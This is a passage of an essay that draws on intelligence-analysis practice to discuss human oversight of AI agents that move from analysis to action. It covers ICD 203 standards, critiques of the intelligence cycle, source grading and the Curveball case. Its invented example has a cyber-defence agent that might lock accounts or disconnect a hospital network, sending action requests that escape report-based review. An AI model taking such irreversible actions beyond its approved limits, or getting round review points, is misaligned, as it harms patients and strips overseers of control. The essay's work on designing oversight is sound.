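# What intelligence analysis teaches about overseeing AI systems that move from analysis to action

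## How collecting, judging and acting are divided

Intelligence analysis turns gathered information into judgments that help a government decide what to do. Intelligence services have long assigned collecting, judging and acting to different people, and have developed rules for handing work from one group to the next. AI systems can now do all three jobs in a single run, so those handoffs may never happen. Intelligence agencies have already begun to use such systems, so which of the old checks still work is a practical question.

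Collection means gathering information from people, intercepts, images, records or open sources (material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news reports). In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits foreigners with access to secrets, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works from satellite and aerial imagery. An assessment is a judgment, drawn from collected information, about what is true or likely. For example, an analyst might study a photograph of trucks outside a missile depot and judge that the missiles will probably move this week. Action is what someone then does in response, such as when a minister expels a diplomat, a commander moves a ship or the police make an arrest.

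This division is based on delegation. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers handing over "their senses and sense-making" to a service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot walk up to the enemy's missiles, so they rely on some people to collect information and others to interpret it, but keep the decision themselves. Because they usually cannot check an assessment by going to look, they depend heavily on how openly the analyst has shown the evidence and the reasoning.

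Intelligence agencies divide collecting, judging and acting less cleanly than the textbook model suggests. That model, the intelligence cycle, runs in a loop from direction through collection, processing and analysis to dissemination, though critics have long doubted that real work follows that order. One agency can also do all three jobs. *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*, from GovCIO Media & Research, lists the CIA's core missions as objective analysis, collection, counterintelligence and covert action at the president's behest. Because the CIA collects, judges and acts, it has to separate them between its own offices and authorities. The firmest line is between assessment and policy. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, the intelligence community informs decisions and makes no policy recommendations.

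### The rules for analysts

The main American rulebook for assessments is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. It grew out of a 2004 reform law in which Congress told the ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality and independence of finished analysis. The office set its first standards in 2007 and revised them in the ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended. The directive contains five general standards:

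- Analysis must be objective, which includes analysts being aware of their own assumptions and open to contrary information.
- It must be independent of political consideration, so that nobody bends a judgment to suit a preferred policy.
- It must be timely enough for its readers to act on.
- It must draw on all available sources, and analysts should point out important gaps.
- It must follow the nine tradecraft standards.

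Tradecraft here means the working methods of analysts. In short form, the nine standards tell them to:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
3. Keep underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show relevance to the customer (the official who will use the work) and address implications.
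6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment changes or continues earlier ones.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

Most of these govern how analysts show their work. Only the eighth concerns accuracy, but the standard is the most accurate judgment that the available information allows. The directive also warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgments for fear of being wrong.

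Analysts train on the standards every year. Each agency reviews a selection of its own products against them and reports annually to the ODNI. The ODNI also evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the community and interviews senior customers. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can complain in confidence to an independent official called an ombuds, though analysts outside the ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first.

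These reviews are periodic and examine finished products. They can improve training and show a pattern of weak sourcing, but they come too late to stop one bad assessment from reaching a minister. Catching it is up to the editors, colleagues and supervisors who read the draft before it goes out, and the customer who reads it before acting. If those readers are removed, the periodic reviews cannot replace the check they provided.

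### One run, no change of hands

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools that change things in the world. It is usually built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The agent's designers give the model a goal and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as tools for searching a database, sending a message or closing an account. The model writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the software stops it.

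In this loop, a request to read a record and a request to shut down a network take the same form: a line of text with the name of a tool and its settings. Nothing in how the model works marks the move from gathering information to acting, so designers who want a distinction have to build it into the surrounding software, for instance by holding some requests until a person approves them.

The US statutory definition of AI, which the ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts for the intelligence agencies, covers systems that perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to "formulate options for information or action". An agent with the right permissions can also carry out one of those options.

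In an invented example, a national cyber-defence centre runs an agent that reads threat reports and the log-in records of the country's hospitals. At 2:40 on a Sunday morning, the records show someone signing in to a hospital pharmacist's account from an unfamiliar internet address. A threat report from three days earlier links that address to a ransomware gang, criminals who scramble an organisation's files and demand payment to restore them. The agent has to judge whether an intruder has taken over the account. The pharmacist might instead be travelling, or the address might have passed to an innocent user since the report came out.

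The agent can do three things about it. It can ask the hospital for more data, which takes time that an intruder could use. It can lock the account, which shuts out one pharmacist, perhaps in the middle of a night shift, until someone unlocks it. Or it can disconnect the hospital's network, which would keep an intruder from spreading to other machines. Disconnecting the network would also cut the wards off from patient records and test results, and this could harm patients in ways that reconnecting it later would not undo.

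In a centre staffed by people, one officer might pull the records, a second might write the assessment, and a third, the duty officer, might decide whether to ring the hospital, whose managers would have their own view about their network. Each of them reads what the last one wrote and can object. The hand-off from assessment to action happens openly, between two people. In the agent's run, it may happen between two lines of text written seconds apart. There may not even be an assessment to read. ICD 203 applies to analytic products, and an agent that goes straight from a log-in record to locking an account need not produce one. A review point, where a person can stop, change or send back the work, exists only if someone has built it into the process.

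Cyber defence suits the case because the need for speed is already putting pressure on the divisions between collecting, judging and acting. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in September 2026 that attacks which recently took hundreds of hours of manual labour now take hours or minutes with AI, as MeriTalk reported. Defenders who wait for a morning meeting may be too late to protect the hospital. That is a real argument for letting the agent act, and any proposal for human review has to answer it.

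### How far agencies have gone by late 2026

Agencies first used AI for narrow tasks. McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) lists image recognition, translation and insider-threat detection among the uses then in service or development, along with an FBI system for ranking tips and a CIA chatbot for open-source material. By mid-2026, agencies were using AI on a larger scale. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes NSA software that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can find the relevant intercepts among millions. It also reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, though it gives no example.

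Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software in the coming years (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). They would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That seems inconsistent with helping to draft key judgments, because these are an assessment's main conclusions and drafting them is a good part of the thinking. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

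Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The event's host, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, calls the same report "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. That term suggests considerably more human work than Ellis's description does, but neither account shows how much of the text a person wrote or checked.

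Analysts are working out how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The Cipher Brief piece lists four open questions, which it credits to Ellis, although the wording may be its author's own: how analysts should source and validate AI-assisted work, how much confidence should go with a machine-generated insight, how analysts can tell AI synthesis from human judgment, and what standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence. All four are about what goes into a report, so they don't cover cases where the AI acts on its own finding and there is no report.

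In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose replacing the intelligence cycle with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination all run at once. The three are current and former CIA strategists giving their own views. Teams of officers and AI systems would make decisions within their mission without referring them to superiors. In the last of three phases, AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. The paper does not explain how people would keep the final decision over opportunities that a machine is already exploiting. The three acknowledge that their plan also depends on substantial advances in AI.

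Military practice is closer to that picture than the CIA's desk tools are. The Cipher Brief reports that AI combined targeting data in real time to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets during the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026. That averages about 340 targets a day, or one about every four minutes.

The official rules hold people responsible but don't specify when a person must step in. Under the ODNI's AI directive of January 2025, staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially shaped the data they receive, unless security prevents it. The directive's status is now uncertain because it was meant to advance a Biden-era memorandum that has since been rescinded. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*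 (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded that memorandum together with "associated guidance", but does not mention the ODNI directive by name.

NSPM-11 orders agencies to adopt AI faster, keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, and requires systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An agent that disconnects the hospital at 2:41 would arguably meet that definition if a duty officer is watching and can reconnect it at 3:00. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that the memorandum does not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires. People had previously initiated action, but the same report described revised Pentagon principles under which AI could do so while people monitor it.

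*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, presents two former officials' somewhat different readings of the memorandum. Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change in its substance and supports its emphasis on human accountability, but argues that such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, thinks the deeper question is who has the authority to set limits on use, and wants Congress to set them. CIA Director John Ratcliffe promised "smart risks" in a speech on 30 June and said that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026), but he did not say at what point in an operation they would decide.

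### Where analysts and models differ

A rule that works on analysts may fail on a model, because many of the rules depend on facts about people. Analysts have careers to protect and colleagues whose respect they want. They hold themselves and their peers to high standards, as a former government officer writes in *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, and their training covers past intelligence failures as well as good method. They also think in idiosyncratic ways, which the officer considers a strength because each analyst's quirks add to what the group can see. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a colleague, because it is likely to share the first copy's blind spots. An ombuds also depends on somebody being troubled enough to raise a concern.

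In other respects the model is much easier to examine. The cyber-defence centre can have its agent judge a case afresh with one source removed, which is impossible with an analyst, who can't be made to forget the case. It can replay the Sunday log-in a thousand times, change the age of the threat report or the hour of the night, and count how often the agent locks the account and how often it cuts off the hospital. The intelligence profession never had that option with people, so it put much of its effort into making analysts write down their reasoning. However, replays cover only the situations that the testers thought to build.

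## The intelligence cycle and its critics

The usual American version of the intelligence cycle has five stages, as Phythian explains in *Understanding the Intelligence Cycle* (2013). In planning and direction, policymakers say what they need to know. Collectors then gather raw information, and technical staff process it by decrypting, translating and filtering it. Analysts weigh what is left and write an assessment. In the last stage, dissemination, the service delivers the assessment to the policymakers, whose new questions start the cycle again. British and NATO versions have four stages because they count processing and analysis as one.

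Anyone looking at this diagram for places to put checks would choose the joins between stages. For the cyber-defence agent and the hospital pharmacist's account, the result might look like this:

| Stage | What happens in the hospital case | Natural check |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Managers tell the agent to watch hospital log-ins for intruders | Someone approves the task and its limits |
| Collection | The agent pulls log-in records and the threat report | Someone confirms that it may read them and that the sources are sound |
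| Processing | It puts times and addresses into one format and drops routine entries | Someone samples what it dropped |
| Analysis | It judges whether an intruder has the account | A second analyst reads the reasoning |
| Dissemination | It sends its finding to the duty officer | The officer reads the finding before deciding |

These checks assume that work pauses between stages, but the cycle's critics say it seldom does, even when people do it. The table also has no row for locking the account or disconnecting the hospital, because the five-stage diagram ends when the customer receives the assessment.

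### Origins in military teaching

An early version of the intelligence cycle included acting on the intelligence. *Intelligence Is for Commanders*, a 1948 book by Robert Glass and Philip Davidson, gave the cycle four phases: direction, collection, processing and use. Glass and Davidson were lieutenant colonels teaching at the US Army's staff college, and wrote for commanders, who receive intelligence and then move troops. Later versions commonly end with dissemination instead, which suits an agency that informs decisions and leaves them to others.

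Kristan Wheaton of Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania found no earlier direct mention of the cycle, according to *Critiques Of The Cycle* (2011), part of a series on Wheaton's blog, Sources and Methods. Army regulations from the First World War listed collection, collation and dissemination as duties but put them in no order. In a chapter of Phythian's book, David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, quotes a slightly older source, a 1940 US Army Air Corps manual that mentions a "sequence or cycle of intelligence procedure". Wheaton suspects that the diagram began as a wartime teaching aid, but has no proof.

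Michael Warner, a US Defense Department historian, thinks an instructor may have borrowed the idea of the cycle from psychology. A 1920 medical article had split thinking into attention, memory, comprehension and combination, and called the sequence the "intelligence process". Psychologists have since found that thought is much less orderly, which is one reason Warner considers the cycle dated.

Agencies never settled on one version of the intelligence cycle. Wheaton compared ten versions, most from American official bodies, and found that collection was the only function common to all. Only three had a separate step for feedback or evaluation. A rule requiring human review "before dissemination" would therefore apply at different points in different agencies. A rule for an AI agent is safer if it names the request that the software must hold for human review, such as a request to disconnect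 a network.

### Parallel work and the gates between stages

Arthur Hulnick, who served seven years in Air Force intelligence and 28 in the CIA, did more than anyone to start the modern debate with his 2006 article "What's Wrong with the Intelligence Cycle". He first learned the cycle at an Air Force school in 1957, and again when he joined the CIA in 1965. Both times he forgot about it once the real work began.

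One of Hulnick's objections is that collection and analysis run in parallel. Analysts can usually start from open sources and their own files, and a new secret report tends to add only a little to what they know. American military doctrine is similar. The Joint Staff manual that Wheaton quotes in Sources and Methods' *Thinking In Parallel* (2014) describes intelligence operations that happen almost simultaneously, some of which staff may bypass. For instance, a request for imagery may go straight to an office that already holds suitable pictures. Under the same doctrine, important raw information should reach the commander and the analyst at the same time.

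Philip Davies, Kristian Gustafson and Ian Rigden, who helped to rewrite British military intelligence doctrine between 2009 and 2011, redrew the cycle as a network. In their "core functions" model, direction, collection, processing and dissemination each connect directly to the other three. A collector can warn a commander without waiting for an analyst, and a briefer can go back to the raw report. Davies and colleagues point out that the cycle can also run backwards, when a dissatisfied customer complains to the briefer, who goes to the analyst, who goes to the collector.

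A loop of four functions has four hand-offs, but a network in which each function can pass work to any of the other three has twelve (4 × 3). Checks at only the loop's four hand-offs would leave the other eight unchecked.

An agent can take any of those routes in seconds. Suppose the centre holds every report from the agent until the duty officer has read it. At 2:40, while still gathering records, the agent sends a request to lock the pharmacist's account so that nobody can tamper with the evidence. It has not submitted a report, so the officer's review does not cover the request. A check on the lock request itself would work at any point in the run.

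In another chapter of the book, Peter Gill and Mark Phythian observe that collecting information, or even the suspicion of it, can affect the people it targets. If an intruder is reading the pharmacist's email, asking the pharmacist by email to confirm the log-in also warns the intruder. So the centre can't assume that a tool used only to request information is harmless.

### Judgments made during collection

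The cycle puts judgment in the analysis stage, but collectors have already made many judgments by then. A raw report generally contains what the collector thinks the analyst needs, as Davies and colleagues note, so analysts often have to go back for the rest. Like the cycle, The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a 2026 proposal to replace it, treats deciding which information to credit and how heavily as part of analysis.

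Wheaton thinks judgment begins earlier still. In Wheaton's alternative, the "Mercyhurst Model", four activities start almost as soon as someone asks an answerable question: building a mental model of the problem, collecting, analysing and planning the final product. All four continue throughout, though each takes up most of the effort at some point. The mental model guides what the analyst looks for, and Wheaton considers it the most likely place for bias to enter. Sources and Methods cites data from more than 130 real projects that used this approach. Those projects may show that it is workable but not, on their own, that another method would have done worse.

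If so much judgment comes early, a review of the final report will miss some of the worst mistakes. Suppose the agent retrieves 4,000 entries and keeps 12, all consistent with an intruder. Among the discarded entries is a help-desk note from Thursday recording that the pharmacist is flying to a conference. The agent's report could reach the wrong conclusion even if every fact in it is true, and a duty officer who sees only the report cannot tell.

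The officer would need to know what the agent searched for and what it discarded. But the officer can't read 3,988 discarded entries at 2:40 in the morning, so most of the checking has to happen beforehand. The centre could run the agent's filter on old cases with known innocent explanations and count how often it discards the entry that would have cleared the account.

### Findings that steer the next search

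Findings redirect the search all the time, although in the textbook cycle feedback comes from customers at the end. Gill and Phythian warn that a cycle can become a closed system that responds mostly to its own output. They propose a "web" with thirteen labelled routes, most of them two-way, linking targeting, collection, analysis, dissemination, action and the agency's store of past work. Culture, outside partners, secrecy, political control and oversight surround the web and influence the process. On one route from analysis back to the data, analysts draw up a profile of suspicious behaviour and use it to search for new suspects.

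With a route like that, an early error can lead the agent to evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the ransomware gang still controls the suspicious address at 60 per cent. It searches for other log-ins from that address and finds two nurses at the same hospital. If it treats the three accounts as independent cases, it will calculate the chance of at least one intruder as 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, which might look high enough to justify disconnecting the hospital.

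But all three cases depend on whether the gang still controls the address. If the gang has given it up, all three log-ins are probably innocent, so the chance of an intruder is still no more than about 60 per cent. It may well be lower, because three colleagues at one address suggest a shared connection, such as a mobile network or a conference hotel. A reviewer who saw only three flagged accounts would probably be more alarmed, but tracing them back to the same threat report should make the reviewer less alarmed.

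In Robert Clark's "target-centric" model, collectors, analysts and customers all contribute to one shared picture of the target and take from it what they need. Sources and Methods' *Departures From The Intelligence Cycle* (2011) praises the model as a description of a healthy relationship between analysts and decision-makers, but finds little guidance in it on how to produce an assessment. A shared picture could help protect the hospital, because a manager there might add that the pharmacist is abroad. But it would also spread the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly marks the account as compromised, everyone sees the label at once, and when colleagues repeat it, the agent may count their agreement as new evidence.

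### Direction, action and deception

Hulnick also argues that policymakers seldom direct intelligence work, and that managers instead look for gaps in what the service knows and set out to fill them. Omand adds that policy officials are often too busy, or too unfamiliar with the subject, to spell out their needs in advance. British ministers cannot tell MI5, the domestic security service, whom to investigate, a deliberate restriction that protects its work from political interference.

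An agent told to watch hospitals for intruders also chooses its own suspects. The manager who approved that task never considered the pharmacist, so the approval gives the pharmacist little protection. Gill and Phythian also find the cycle unclear about how a service stops pursuing a threat. The centre would need someone to decide when to take an address off the suspect list. Otherwise, the agent could spend years locking out innocent people who started using the address later.

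Hulnick's other main complaint is that the cycle leaves out covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, and counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating hostile spies. Hulnick's "matrix" gives both the same standing as collection and analysis. Some scholars reply that covert action is separate from intelligence and doesn't belong in a model of it. Gill and Phythian find that division artificial when the same organisations do both, using the same secret methods. The argument is easier to settle for AI agents, because if an agent can disconnect a hospital, a model of its work must include that action, whatever people call it.

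Omand's revised cycle has a step for this called "action-on", the signals intelligence officers' term for getting authority to act on a report. The step separates knowing something from having permission to act on it, and designers can do the same for an agent. The centre could let the agent read every log-in record in the country without authorising it to disconnect anything.

Leaving out counterintelligence creates a different weakness, because the diagram doesn't account for an opponent. If a gang learned that the centre's agent disconnects any hospital with three suspicious log-ins, it could stage three and get the hospital disconnected. Checks for honest mistakes might not catch this, because the log-ins would be real and the agent would be following its rules correctly.

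In Warner's reading of American history since 1940, warning failures cluster in three situations: when US pressure pushes an adversary towards a surprise attack, when the target is a dictatorship, and when a state is secretly developing weapons of mass destruction. In all three, an opponent is actively hiding information. Warner advises recognising these situations and becoming more cautious at every stage. The hospital centre could similarly require more evidence before disconnections during weeks when a gang is known to be laying false trails.

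More caution usually takes more time, and a cyberattack may leave very little. Warner accepts that at the moment of attack there is no room for a human commander, and quotes US Air Force doctrine that such speed may require rules set in advance. People would then make the important decisions when they write the rules for what the agent may do alone.

### The case for keeping the cycle

Davies and colleagues think much of the criticism comes from taking the diagram of the intelligence cycle too literally. They distinguish reading it as a set of procedures from reading it as a set of concepts. On the second reading, it was only ever a simple aid to thinking about how certain kinds of work relate to each other. They compare it to a programmer's flow chart, which may fit on one page while the finished program runs to thousands of tangled lines. The chart describes the code poorly but can still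 explain what the code is for.

Their experience with the British forces supports this view. Traditionalists objected to the new network because they could not find the old cycle in it. When the team drew the cycle back in as one route through the network, most of the resistance faded, and the forces adopted the combined diagram. Even some critics see a use for the original cycle. Omand says it may help newcomers remember all the necessary skills. Hulnick considers it fairly accurate for tactical intelligence in the field and for business intelligence, and warns that heavily modified versions become almost incomprehensible.

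This is a good defence of the cycle as a lesson for people, who soon find out on the job how the work really goes, but software designers may never find out. After software tools for analysts had failed to catch on, Youn-ah Kang and John Stasko of Georgia Tech studied how intelligence professionals work. They found that designers mistakenly believed analysts reach an answer through a sequence of steps. Sources and Methods reports that many of the tools supported one step and did not fit into the rest of the work.

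A team that designs oversight for an AI agent from the same diagram could easily repeat that error. It would do better to treat the cycle as a list of duties. Somebody has to answer for the question the agent pursues, the records it reads, the entries it drops, the conclusion it reaches and the people it tells, even when the agent does all five in a minute. The list should also cover how the conclusion is used, as the 1948 version did.

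### Proposals to flatten or replace it

By 2026, some writers wanted to use AI to do away with the cycle's separate stages. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes a "flattened" cycle. Collection and analysis would intertwine, software would do most of the processing with "humans on the loop" (watching, and able to step in), and dissemination would become a continuing conversation with policymakers. The proposal is modeled on counterterrorism over the past 25 years, in which intelligence and operations merged and each action quickly changed what agencies looked for next.

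The piece acknowledges that every hand-off adds control as well as delay. It says flattening would keep rigour and structure, but doesn't explain what would replace the control lost with the hand-offs. Counterterrorism is also an awkward precedent. Gill and Phythian point out that with armed drones, the same people watch the target, judge what they see and can fire, and the compressed timescale can lead them to hit the wrong person.

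*After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes replacing the cycle altogether. Under its plan, analysts would record their judgments as structured data while they work, including how reliable a source is and how much weight a piece of information deserves. Every catalogued item would carry a record of its source, the system action that brought it up and each analyst's decision about it. The analysis would update continuously, and customers could question it at any time and get answers suited to their own exposure. The system would preserve each judgment as first made and score it once events showed whether it was right. The plan leaves judgment to people, unlike Grunspan and colleagues' "Emergent Intelligence", which would have AI exploit opportunities by itself.

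The paper was written by people who build systems of this kind, and it acknowledges that they have no long track record yet. It says that the design makes accuracy measurable but does not by itself make analysts more accurate. Its claim that accuracy would become measurable "for the first time in history" is overstated, because Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which the paper mentions, had already scored people's probability judgments against events.

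Their records would help most with collectors' judgments. If the hospital centre logged each search and discarded entry, an investigator could find the help-desk note on Monday and see why the agent had dropped it. But under the Cipher Brief proposal, only catalogued items would have a history, and software would do the high-volume triage. An entry that the software never flagged might never reach an analyst or leave a record of a decision.

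Records help much less with bypassed gates, because a log does not stop an action. The centre might have a perfect account of how the agent disconnected the hospital at 2:41 based on one old threat report, but the wards would still have lost their test results. The plan also keeps facts about the customer separate from the shared analysis until the last possible moment. This protects confidential data, but the danger to patients is one of those facts, and an agent that can disconnect a network needs it before acting.

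The plan offers a partial remedy for errors that reinforce themselves. When a judgment turns out wrong, analysts could trace the failure to a particular source or weighting and correct it. Until then, the same design could spread the error, because it would generate new predictions from the stored judgments and let customers' questions shape what analysts study next. Scoring predictions also becomes harder once the system acts. If the agent predicts a ransomware attack, disconnects the hospital and no attack follows, analysts may not be able to tell whether the disconnection prevented an attack or none was coming.

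The most important limit comes from the paper's reason for keeping human analysts. According to the paper, a model can explain its conclusions fluently, but nobody can rely on the explanation as a faithful record of why it reached them. The judgments the paper proposes to preserve are therefore human ones. When the hospital agent works alone on a Sunday night, no analyst is there to record a judgment, and the agent's explanation is unreliable for the same reason. Ordinary software can still log which records the agent read and which tools it asked to use, but to find out whether the threat report caused the decision, the centre would have to run the case again without the report.

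## Checking the sources

The case against the hospital pharmacist's account rests mainly on one threat report, which links an internet address to a ransomware gang. Before locking the account, a careful duty officer would want to know who traced the address, how, and whether anyone else had independently reached the same finding. American intelligence analysts have to answer such questions in writing.

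### What a report must disclose

A companion directive, ICD 206, sets out how analysts should meet ICD 203's first tradecraft standard, which covers how to describe sources. The Federation of American Scientists dates the current version of ICD 206 to 22 January 2015.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on a source. The note gives the originator, the date and enough detail for a reader to find the source. It should point to the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst who read about the ransomware gang in a newsletter should therefore go back to the security firm that traced the address.

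Analysts also write a source descriptor, a short account of what affects a source's quality, such as its access, motives, age, possible bias and possible use for deception. A source summary statement covers all the sources together, identifying which matter most to the main judgments and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. The directive strongly encourages these summaries but does not require them.

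Two provisions limit what the directive can do. In a crisis, analysts may send a report without its sourcing and reissue it in full within 30 days, which is too late for an officer deciding whether to cut off a hospital. Analysts must also take their descriptors of secret sources from the collectors' own reports, so they have little to pass on if the collectors never investigated a source.

### Grading the source and the claim

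Many services grade raw reports with the Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. It rates the source with a letter and the claim with a number.

| Source reliability | Claim credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
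| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number reflects how well the claim fits everything else the service knows. Raters are supposed to decide them separately, because a good source can pass on a mistake and a habitual liar can tell the truth. F and 6 mean that the rater has too little information to judge, so a new source starts at F, however convincing the story.

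In practice, raters tend to give a report matching grades for reliability and credibility. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which 87 per cent of the rated reports got A1, B2, C3 or another matching pair, and 74 per cent got B2. Some matching is reasonable, since good sources tend to send true reports, but a grade given to three-quarters of reports does little to help anyone choose between them. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from their school's answers on 15 per cent of reliability grades and 49 per cent of credibility grades. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help.

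Samet tested how officers read the grades. Thirty-seven Army captains near the end of an intelligence course answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Only ten treated the letter and the number as independent. The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations, but not on what the labels meant. One captain took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40 per cent chance of truth and another took it to mean 80 per cent, while estimates for "not usually reliable" ranged from 15 to 70 per cent. On average they gave a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) a 75 per cent chance of being true, and an improbable claim from a completely reliable source (A5) only 38 per cent. So wrongly marking a claim "confirmed" can lead readers to largely discount a warning about its source.

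Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people outside the profession. The analysts rated E1 information as more accurate than A5 information but A5 as more trustworthy, so the wording of the question affected which half of the code they relied on more. Earlier work had found that people are less consistent in judging codes whose halves disagree. Kelly and colleagues could not confirm this. With a different way of scoring consistency, their analysts were least consistent on the codes whose halves matched.

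Samet proposed replacing the code with a single probability that the report is true. That would remove the vague labels but hide the difference between a source with a mixed record and one nobody has checked. Neither Samet's probability estimates nor Kelly and colleagues' ratings included the letter F, which marks an untested source, so they don't show how much weight readers give a plausible story from such a source.

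An AI system makes it fairly easy to grade the source and the claim separately. The hospital centre could have one run of a model grade the security firm on its past reports, without being given the new claim, and another grade the claim without being given the firm's name. Ordinary software would then combine the results. This would prevent either run from copying the other's grade, though both might still make the same mistake.

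### The Curveball case

*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts how Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi, arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, about secret factories for biological weapons. The Germans and Americans gave him the code name Curveball.

The BND interviewed him nearly twice a week for a year and a half, according to the blog Musings on Iraq (2011). He claimed to have supervised construction work on seven mobile laboratories at a warehouse, and said they began producing biological weapons in 1997. He also described an accident that had killed several people. In fact, the warehouse had fired him in 1995 for trying to steal money. When the BND confronted him with his former boss's denials, he went back on his story. He later told the Guardian that the BND continued to take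 him seriously even after that, according to DefenceTalk's summary of the interview.

Janabi spoke in English and Arabic, the BND wrote up the interviews in German, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated those into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human-intelligence branch sent out almost 100 reports from him. The branch saw itself only as a conduit and left analysts to judge his credibility. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre, found his account technically plausible and consistent with older intelligence, including imagery. These checks were a reasonable test of the story, but they could not show that Janabi had been where he claimed to be. The presidential commission that later investigated called the DIA branch's failure even to try to validate his reporting "a major failure in operational tradecraft", a finding that 911plus reproduces.

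Only one American met Janabi before the war, a Defense Department officer who went in May 2000 to see whether he showed signs of exposure to a biological agent or of vaccination against one. The medical result was inconclusive. Prados writes that the officer worried that Janabi might be an alcoholic and was not sure that he "was who he said he was".

The official wording nevertheless grew firmer. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed the claim to a single source and said the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq "continues to produce" biological agents. In September 2002 the CIA director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had the mobile units. The national estimate on Iraq's weapons, issued that October, relied mainly on Janabi for the same claim, though American officers still had no direct access to him.

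That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, asked the BND's representative in Washington about Janabi. Drumheller recalled receiving a private warning about the source. Tenet wrote that the representative later denied calling Janabi a fabricator, and had warned only that he was a single source whom nobody could verify. Either warning should have led to more cautious wording than "we know".

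In December Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, pressed the Germans further. They refused to vouch for the material or to hand over the interview transcripts. Henoch described her concerns in an email that circulated at CIA headquarters, and John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, ordered the two sides to settle their differences. At their meeting, WINPAC's analysts, who had already used Janabi's claims in the national estimate, criticised the operations officers for doubting them, and the meeting ended in deadlock. On 20 December a cable from Berlin brought a letter to Tenet in which the head of the BND repeated that the Americans could not question Janabi directly. Tenet says he never saw the letter and had heard only that the Germans had cleared the material for use.

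President Bush repeated the claim about mobile plants in the State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. The next day, Secretary of State Colin Powell's staff began several days at CIA headquarters, reviewing item by item the speech he was due to give at the United Nations making the case against Iraq. Powell wanted to use only solid information. Drumheller says he warned McLaughlin in person that the source was probably a fabricator, and warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not recall the meeting, and Tenet remembered a call about a phone number. On 5 February Powell presented Janabi's story to the Security Council.

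Drogin and Goetz (2005), in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, interviewed five senior BND officials, who said that the Bush administration and the CIA had repeatedly exaggerated Curveball's claims. His handlers say they told the Americans the information was "not proven". After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had mobile production plants. The CIA formally withdrew his reporting only in 2004. In 2011 Janabi, the man code-named Curveball, admitted to the Guardian that he had made the story up (republished by Common Dreams, 2011).

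Several people could have stopped the claim, but each of them lacked something:

| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The BND | Direct access to Janabi and the transcripts | Control over how Washington used his claims |
| The DIA's human-intelligence branch | The BND's reports | Access to him, and any belief that vetting him was its job |
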